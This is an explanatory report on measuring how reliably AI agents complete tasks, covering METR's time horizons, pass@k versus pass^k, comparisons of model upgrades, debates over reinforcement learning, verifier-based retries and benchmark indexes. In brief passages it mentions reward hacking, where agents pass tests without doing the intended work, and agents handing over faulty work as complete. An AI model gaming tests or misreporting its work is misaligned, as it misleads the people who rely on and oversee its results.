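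METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed the best-known measure of performance on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task sooner than that, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

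METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. These people haven't seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might be much faster.

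An agent then gets six fresh runs at each task, and software scores each one as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the test without doing the intended work. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the success rate falling as the human time $t$ increases:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls with length. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

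$$p\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80%, the term in brackets is ¼. If $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if $\beta$ is ½, it is one-sixteenth. An agent's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, METR initially reported 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts.

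### What a 50% horizon means for a single task

A two-hour horizon could mean that an agent has a 50% chance of solving every two-hour task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon, which take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

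With six runs per task, that means a pass@6 of about 67% and a pass^6 of about 33%. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task, those figures would be 98% and 2%. GPT-5 therefore lies between agents A and B, and trying again helps it less than you would expect from its average. If it has a 50% chance on each task in the mixed third, a second attempt raises its overall chance of success from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

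Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency across 26 AI systems and all of METR's tasks. They measured how often a system's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. This happened for 83% of the system-task pairs, compared with the about 60% expected if the runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right success rate for each task.

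An 80% horizon is therefore also an average over tasks, so an agent with an 80% horizon of one hour may complete a particular one-hour task in fewer than four runs out of five.

### Extending the curve to 99%

Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability, and the formula gives a horizon for any success rate. For example, if an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.56 and a 99% horizon of only 11 seconds.

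The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then declines as radioactive material decays, halving with every additional $h$ of task length:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h} \qquad\qquad p\text{-horizon} = h\,\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

This is the 100-step calculation with minutes of human work in place of steps. Ord found that it fit METR's early results reasonably well. Its estimates differ greatly from the logistic curve's at high success rates, even though both curves have a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

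| Success rate | Horizon from the logistic curve | Horizon from Ord's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 95% | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 11 seconds | 10 minutes |

Neither 99% figure is very reliable. Ord's curve overestimates this agent's 80% horizon nearly fourfold. It would also put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 44 minutes, well above METR's figure of 25. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the average success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer than it would for any single kind of task. The logistic curve matches the 80% figure in the example only because the example uses that figure to set $\beta$, and the curve may not have the right shape closer to 100%.

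METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It explains that an accurate figure would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to measure how long people take to do them. The result would also depend heavily on the method and on any broken tasks.

METR expects the horizon at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. That may be true, but a company couldn't work out from the growth rate whether the 99% horizon today is 11 seconds or 10 minutes.

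### How failures on easy tasks raise the 50% horizon

The published 50% and 80% figures also depend on the choice of curve. In a March 2026 research note, METR examined this dependence using Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon it put at 11 hours 59 minutes. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve has a lower 80% horizon and a higher 50% horizon.

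The note shows the size of the effect by replacing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours. Applying the formula to the rounded 50% and 80% horizons from the altered results gives a 99% horizon of nearly 4 minutes, about 20 times the 11 seconds in the earlier example.

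This property makes it harder to separate the floor from the ceiling. If a new model stops making silly mistakes on five-minute tasks but is otherwise unchanged, its 50% horizon can go down. A reader would mistake that for a loss of capability on long tasks.

The note reports results for several reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One alternative multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that an occasional failure on an easy task would no longer distort the rest of the curve.

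The note also compared how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same $\beta$ for every model did best. With a shared $\beta$, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so publishing it alongside the 50% horizon adds no information about whether one model is more dependable than another. The slopes may still differ between models, but METR's data are too noisy to estimate each one well.

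Errors in the human times have a similar effect to failures on easy tasks. The note estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of 3 of the true value, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. If a task labeled 30 minutes really takes two hours, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a short task and lowers the 80% horizon. The longest time labels are probably too high on average, which inflates the 50% horizon of the best models. Correcting for both would reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by roughly a third and raise its 80% horizon by about 9%, although the note treats these corrections as very uncertain.

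### Which tasks are on the list

The choice of tasks affects the result more than the choice of curve. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks for version 1.1 of the measure, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the original GPT-4's fell by 35%, to 3.5 minutes. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to noise between runs.

Long tasks are particularly scarce. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions, so the times for the other 26 are estimates. When the March note left out publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from removing a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had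 memorized them.

Because the test has so few long tasks, its margins of error are very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally and notes that the test can barely distinguish between models at this level. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

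### How fast horizons have grown

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. METR's 50% time horizons doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. With the 228-task suite, they doubled every 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023, and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with different treatments of the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times would shift all the horizons up or down together without changing the growth rate. ErnestScribbler points out that the growth rate could change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest.

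But equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal improvements. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results with statistical models that estimate each task's difficulty for AI systems and let that difficulty rise unevenly with the time the task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

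Their models predicted results on unseen task families better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the finding is only weak evidence against recent figures. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their estimate of each system's general ability instead of its horizon, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

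Nguyen and Fithian also caution that the pattern might not continue on longer tasks. METR began adding such tasks in its November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding.

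In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't grade such work as pass or fail, so the success rate depends on who grades it and how strictly. Even on software tasks, METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automated tests grade the work. A model with a long horizon on checkable tasks may therefore not do as well on equally long tasks of other kinds.

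### Comparing agents with people

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, has objected to the 50% threshold because work that succeeds only half the time isn't reliable. A company couldn't leave an agent alone with a 12-hour job just because the agent has a 12-hour horizon. Opus 4.6's results support the objection, since its 80% horizon, which still allows one failure in five, was only a little over an hour.

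A common reply is that the right standard is human reliability rather than 100%, because people also fail at long tasks. METR's horizons aren't based on human reliability, because the human times come only from successful attempts. If one expert finishes a task in eight hours and three others give up, it still counts as an eight-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, in some cases because too few people succeeded. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, the agents' horizons rose by 28–47%.

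A human-reliability horizon would be the task length at which an agent succeeds as often as experts do on the same tasks. To find it, evaluators would fit one curve to the agent's results and another to the experts' results, including the experts' failures, and see where the two cross.

The crossing point could be misleading by itself. Suppose experts complete 98% of 10-minute tasks, 85% of 1-hour tasks and 45% of 8-hour tasks. On the logistic curve from the earlier example, the agent would complete about 92%, 80% and 56%. The curves cross between one and eight hours, and the agent is less reliable than the experts on all tasks shorter than the crossing point. A company that read the crossing point as "safe up to this length" would give the agent the very tasks on which experts are more reliable. Evaluators would do better to publish both success rates at each length.

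Human reliability on short tasks is a demanding standard. METR's March note mentions research that puts people's failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. By the rule of three, confirming that an agent fails no more than 1 time in 200 takes about 600 runs without a failure.

A fair human baseline is hard to get on long tasks. A contractor may give up on a 20-hour task out of boredom, and an employee who knows the project might succeed where a newcomer fails. The time limit also affects the result, since some people who fail in eight hours would succeed in twelve. Even with a fair baseline, an agent that succeeds as often as a person isn't necessarily as safe to rely on. A person who can't finish a job will often say so, and the employer can then assign it to someone else. If an agent hands over faulty work as complete, the employer may not find out until the work has been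 used.

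## How to tell whether a new model raised the floor, the ceiling or both

An evaluator can tell what a new model has changed by running it and its predecessor many times on the same tasks, then grouping the tasks by how often the old model succeeded. Progress on tasks the old model never solved raises the ceiling, while progress on tasks it sometimes solved mostly raises the floor.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

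The comparison has five steps:

1. Choose the tasks, scaffold, tools and limits on time and tokens, and use the same ones for both models.
2. Run the old model at least ten times on each task, and sort the tasks into those it never solves, sometimes solves and nearly always solves.
3. Run both models again on every task, with the same number of runs each.
4. Use only these new runs to calculate pass@1, pass@k and pass^k for each model, both overall and within each group.
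5. Estimate the uncertainty of each difference by resampling tasks, keeping both models' runs of a task together.

The old model needs a second set of runs because the first set makes some tasks look harder or easier than they are. If its success rate on a task is 10%, it will fail all ten sorting runs 35% of the time. An evaluator who reused those runs as the baseline would see an apparent rise from 0% to 10% even if the new model were identical. If the old model's success rate is 90%, it will pass all ten runs just as often, and an identical new model will then seem worse.

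One run per task isn't enough even to rank models. In a test of four models, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that scoring a single run per question changed the ranking 29.3% of the time.

Suppose the tasks fall into three equal groups, and the old model's success rates on them are 0%, 60% and 95%. The table compares two possible upgrades.

| Model | Success rates in the three groups | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
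|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0%, 60%, 95% | 51.7% | 66.3% | 28.4% |
| Upgrade A | 0%, 95%, 99% | 64.7% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Upgrade B | 30%, 60%, 95% | 61.7% | 94.1% | 28.5% |

The averages are only three points apart, but Upgrade A mainly raises the floor and Upgrade B mainly raises the ceiling. Upgrade A doubles pass^5. It barely changes pass@5 because the old model already had a 99% chance of solving a task in the middle group at least once in five runs. Upgrade B adds 28 points to pass@5 by solving tasks the old model never solved. It adds almost nothing to pass^5 because an agent that solves a task 30% of the time solves it five times in a row only 0.2% of the time.

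Many real upgrades will raise both the floor and the ceiling to some degree. If a third upgrade raised the first group to 80% and left the others unchanged, pass@5 would rise by 33 points and pass^5 by 11. The overall scores also can't show where a gain came from. Raising a group from 20% to 60% lifts its pass@5 from 67% to 99%, although the old model could already solve every task in it. Distinguishing that kind of gain from new abilities requires the results for each group.

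### Tasks that got worse

A better average can hide tasks on which the new model is worse, as it did in the banking-support tests by Milletarì and Kundu. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for such tasks in two pairs of small models. Each model answered each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro exam ten times. Accuracy rose from 37.0% for Llama 3 to 38.6% for Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3.

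The method comes from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient has really improved. It divides the change in the success rate on a question by an estimate of the noise:

$$\text{RCI}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2+\text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}}$$

Here SEM is the standard error of measurement, which depends on how well the two halves of a model's runs agree. The change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

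Most questions showed no reliable change, partly because these small models got many of them right every time or wrong every time. Cacioli excluded the 1,048 questions on which both Llama models scored 0% or both scored 100%. Of the remaining 952, Llama 3.1 did better on 34% and worse on 28%. Of the 652 that remained for the Qwen pair, the newer model did better on 47% and worse on 39%. The losses also varied by subject, with Llama getting worse at physics and Qwen at law.

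Some of these changes are probably noise. The method uses a single noise estimate for all questions, although results vary most on questions with a success rate near 50%. For Llama, a difference of two successes in ten was enough to count as reliable. If both models had a true success rate of 50%, a difference that large would occur by chance half the time. The paper's counts for Llama are also inconsistent. The percentages above imply 591 changed questions, while other figures in the paper give 426.

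But chance is unlikely to explain many of the changes. Accuracy on half of those 426 questions changed by at least 50 percentage points, and chance alone produces a difference that large at most about 4% of the time. For Qwen, the median change was 90 points, so on many questions the model went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong or the reverse.

Success rates were especially likely to fall on questions that Llama 3 usually got right. Of the 187 analyzed questions that it got right at least 80% of the time, the success rate fell on 105 and rose on none. The analysis exaggerates this pattern because it leaves out the questions that both models always got right, and because it uses the same runs to sort the questions and to measure the change.

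Cacioli also checked what a single run at temperature zero would have found for the Llama pair. It missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes it did show were not reliable.

Evaluators should therefore report how many tasks improved and how many got worse, along with the average. For a task that matters on its own, they can use Fisher's exact test, which doesn't assume that all tasks are equally noisy. With ten runs of each model, a drop from ten successes to five gives a p-value of 0.03, while a drop from ten to six gives 0.09. So with ten runs, evaluators can detect a collapse on one task but not a moderate decline, and if they check hundreds of tasks, they will see a few apparent collapses by chance.

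### Differences that can pass for an upgrade

The new model may succeed more often because it uses more computation. On Google DeepMind's elementary questions, raising GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort alone increased its pass^4 by 7 points. Evaluators can give both models the same token limit or compare them at equal cost. If the new model uses four times as many tokens per run, it may be fairer to compare each run with four runs of the old model. An old model with a 60% success rate solves a task at least once in four runs 97% of the time, which may be good enough if the user can recognize the successful run.

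A better scaffold can also raise both scores. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes software that helps a coding agent reproduce a bug and diagnose it while the program runs. The paper compares this scaffold with two others, running each five times on 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro with GPT-5.4-mini. SWE-Doctor had the highest average, 54.0%. It also solved the most issues at least once and the most issues all five times. A company that introduced this scaffold along with a new model could easily credit the model with the whole gain.

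Saturation hides real changes. If the old model already solves every task at least once in five runs, pass@5 can't rise, even if the new model can solve harder tasks. Pass^k has the same problem near zero. If the success rate per run on a task improves from 10% to 40%, pass^5 rises from almost zero to only 1%. Evaluators can avoid this by including tasks of widely varying difficulty and reporting several values of $k$.

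A higher ceiling can barely show up in pass@$k$ when $k$ is small. Suppose an upgrade raises the success rate per attempt from 0% to 1% on every task in the hardest third. Overall pass@5 rises by 1.6 percentage points, while pass@100 rises by 21.

### Whether reinforcement learning raises the ceiling

The best-studied case of this problem involves reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to make models reason better. It starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. RLVR then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it never sees a correct solution to a problem it always fails. RLVR might therefore raise only the floor.

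Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this is what happens. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The tests covered six math benchmarks, coding, and problems with images, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but their base models usually caught up when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and math questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$.

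They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The table gives its results on 821 problems that weren't in the training set.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The average nearly tripled while the ceiling fell by 5 points, or about 43 problems. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. After training, there were more problems that models solved on nearly every run, but also more that they failed on every run. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce but doesn't teach it new ones. Distillation, in which a model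 learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise pass@k well above the base model's.

#### Whether large k rewards lucky guesses

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries, so a high pass@1024 may be weak evidence of mathematical ability.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* and proposed counting a run as a success only if its reasoning is also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and had a smaller model check the reasoning several times. The base model caught up as before on the ordinary measure, but on the stricter one the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The difference was much less clear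 on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

The objection weakens the evidence from AIME, but it can't explain all of what Yue and colleagues found. They saw the same pattern in coding, where a guess will rarely pass a full set of tests. They also read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one run reached the answer by valid reasoning. Six cases is a small sample, but Wen and colleagues rely on an 8-billion-parameter judge, which may misjudge difficult proofs.

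They also prove that this kind of training makes correct reasoning more likely, assuming that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. The proof applies to problems the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. It therefore supports a gain in the floor but doesn't show whether training helps with problems the model always fails.

Another reply was that the early experiments had stopped too soon. ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged training, suggested that earlier work had often covered a single subject and ended before the model could explore. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training but acknowledged a loss in pass@k. They also cite AceReason-Nemotron, also from 2025, which found significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024 and a lasting lead over the base model on recent coding problems.

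Some claims of new abilities rest on a $k$ too small to settle the question. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) inferred that three trained models had acquired stronger reasoning because they were still ahead of their base models at $k = 16$, the largest value it tested. Many of the base models in the Yue experiments overtook their trained versions only at higher values of $k$.

#### Why training can lower the ceiling

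Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain the decline by asking how much pass@k gains from a small increase in a problem's success rate $p$:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For large $k$, this becomes tiny as soon as $p$ is more than a few percent. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one in eight succeeds, pass@256 is almost 100%, and more training on that problem can barely raise it. That training still makes the model favor its most common solutions, so on other problems the model may lose the rare approach that worked. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that easy problems benefit from this narrowing, while problems near the model's limit need varied attempts.

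To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They then developed a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes.

The published results don't include pass^k, but we can calculate pass^2 from them. The chance that at least one of two runs succeeds plus the chance that both succeed always equals twice the average success rate, so pass^2 is $2 \times \text{pass@1} - \text{pass@2}$. The table gives pass^2 for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version trained with GRPO (a common RLVR method) and one trained with BBG.

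| Benchmark | Model | Pass@1 | Pass^2 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Base | 64.5% | 52.8% | 96.2% |
| | GRPO | 77.5% | 73.3% | 93.0% |
| | BBG | 75.6% | 69.6% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 3.4% | 53.3% |
| | GRPO | 10.8% | 6.5% | 46.7% |
| | BBG | 9.9% | 4.7% | 63.3% |

Ordinary training raised the floor on MATH-500 by 20 points and lowered the ceiling by 3. BBG raised the floor by slightly less and preserved the ceiling. The AIME 2025 results suggest the same pattern, but the test has only 30 problems. Its pass@256 scores represent 16, 14 and 19 correct answers, some of which may be guesses.

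Part of the floor gain may come from better formatting. Chen and colleagues found that the base model's scores rose when they accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was correct. They attribute some of the early gain from training to the model learning to present answers in the format the grader requires.

In the same study, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable later. The base model may have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems all along, since a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time would still fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

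No finite number of failures can show that a model's success rate is zero. A language model gives nearly every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts even a poor model would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to a realistic number of attempts. "Beyond the base model's ability" therefore has a clear meaning only for a stated number of attempts, $k$.

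#### Agents and larger models

An agent might benefit more from this training, because its later actions can build on what it found earlier. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest set of questions required a second search that depended on the result of the first, such as identifying a film's director and then looking up the director's nationality.

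On a single run, the trained agent did slightly worse than the original, solving 33.5% of the questions compared with 36.3%. Over 64 runs, it solved 81 of the 100 questions at least once, compared with 77 for the original. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues take it as evidence that reinforcement learning teaches agents new capabilities. But the trained agent solved only five questions that the original never solved, and it failed one that the original did solve. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues' own analysis of the agent's searches also suggests that training mostly made it better at choosing among strategies it already had.

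The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A third version of the model learned to copy worked examples for the same 200 training questions and solved only 73 of the test questions. This version missed nine questions that the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved, and solved one that the agent missed.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a model with a trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest in the Yue experiments. In an early "discovery" phase, the model became able to solve a wider range of problems. In a long "sharpening" phase, it solved problems within that range more reliably. Chen and colleagues saw new problems become solvable at a similar point in training, so the two sides of the dispute may have been describing different stages of the same process.

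A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that training makes a model more dependable where it already succeeds and may produce new abilities near the edge of what it can do. The evidence for greater dependability is strong. New abilities are plausible, and BBG shows that this training doesn't have to lower the ceiling. But most of the experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and none compared a leading commercial model with its own base model, so they don't show how much of the recent progress in leading commercial models came from a higher ceiling.

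### Turning a ceiling into a floor without training

A user who can check results can get more dependable results from an existing agent by running it until an attempt passes the check. If each use allows up to k attempts, the success rate per use becomes the agent's original pass@k. The table shows this for the old model in the worked example, with up to five attempts and a perfect verifier. It also shows the effect of taking the most common answer from five runs, assuming that all wrong runs give the same wrong answer.

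| System | Average success | Five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, one attempt | 51.7% | 28.4% |
| Old model, majority of five | 56.0% | 38.1% |
| Old model, up to five checked attempts | 66.3% | 65.0% |
| Upgrade A, one attempt | 64.7% | 57.5% |

With a perfect verifier, the old model is more dependable than upgrade A, but it needs about 2.6 attempts per task on average, and most of the extra attempts go to tasks it never solves. Neither method can reproduce upgrade B, because repeated attempts don't help an agent with a 0% success rate.

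Milletarì and Kundu point out that the benefit of retrying a long task may not justify the large amount of time and computation it takes. Some actions also can't be retried safely. For example, if an agent refunds the wrong customer, the damage is done before anyone checks the result.

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong work limits what retries can achieve. Suppose it accepts every correct result and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted result is correct is

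$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $f$ at 10%, an agent with a 60% success rate ends up correct 94% of the time, but one with a 1% success rate ends up correct only 9% of the time. The second agent produces so many wrong results that most of the results that pass the tests are wrong. More attempts don't change these figures. Weak tests therefore do the most harm on the hardest tasks, where users depend on them most.

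Majority voting needs no verifier, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Otherwise, it can make the model wrong more consistently. On a yes-or-no question, a vote of 101 runs is correct about 98% of the time if the model's success rate is 60%, but only about 2% of the time if it is 40%.

Voting also requires a way to recognize matching answers. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that grouping equivalent answers, such as "0.5" and "one half", can turn a correct minority into a majority. Matching is much harder for essays or large programs, because two good results may have little text in common.

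*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that clarifying the task improved both performance and reliability in agents that operate a computer. The agents could still follow different plans on different runs, so the researchers also tried giving them information from earlier runs. An evaluator who does this is testing an agent with memory, and its runs are no longer independent.

### When every run makes the same mistake

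Retries and voting rely on errors that vary from run to run, but coding agents often repeat the same ones. In a 2026 experiment, four models made 1,750 runs on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run but solved the problem on only 44% of them. Gemini submitted a fix on 70% of its runs and solved the problem on 50%.

In the most common kind of failure, an agent misunderstood the bug and submitted a plausible fix on all five runs of a task, but none passed the tests. This accounted for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's. A company that monitored only whether the agent finished, or whether its runs agreed, would have missed these failures. Short prompts asking the agents to take more care before editing didn't solve the problem.

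Tests that the agent writes may not catch such an error, because they can contain the same misunderstanding. The company needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the task, such as a test written by the person who reported the bug. It also needs some tasks where the right action is to do nothing. When the experimenters gave the models code with the bug already fixed, most of the models edited it anyway.

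## How benchmark suites weigh reliability against peak scores

A composite index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so its designers have to decide how much credit a model gets for repeating its successes. The two best-known indexes, from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, give no credit for this because both start from average scores. Agents A and B, which each average 70%, would therefore score the same.

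### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, weights knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge at 25% each. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* (version 5.0.1, November 2026) lists nine tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks × runs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of source files | 91 × 1 | 15% |
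| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated office apps | 657 × 1 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 × 5 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source programs | 132 × 3 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through a command line | 66 × 3 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 70 × 3 | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 × 5 | 10% |
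| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 × 1 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | A cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam | 1,000 × 1 | 10% |

Tests with a single run carry 45% of the weight. The others have three or five runs per task, but Artificial Analysis averages them, so the extra runs only make the average more precise.

Some of the tests do penalize a lapse within a run. Each GDP.pdf task has about 13 criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about half its attempts. An AutomationBench run scores zero if the agent breaks a "guardrail", a condition that was met at the start and should have stayed that way. These rules prevent good work from offsetting a serious mistake, but they don't measure whether the model would succeed if it tried the same task again.

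Artificial Analysis also removes problems and benchmarks that have become too easy. The full CritPt set has 70 problems, and the Index leaves out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. If a new model failed those 30 problems one time in ten, its average on the full set would drop by 4.3 points, but its Index score wouldn't change. Artificial Analysis has also removed whole benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025 in January 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced two agent tests in June, it said the harder versions "better separate frontier models".

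### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index has no fixed weights. It fits a statistical model to scores from 59 benchmarks and covers 264 AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Few AI models have taken every benchmark, so the method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

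$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability (its index score) and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model should score 50% when the two are equal. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult, at 145.4 on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But a model that goes from 140 to 150 should gain 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and only 20 on WeirdML.

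Variation between runs enters only as part of the noise. The model expects scores on each benchmark to scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu_{m,b}(1-\mu_{m,b})}$$

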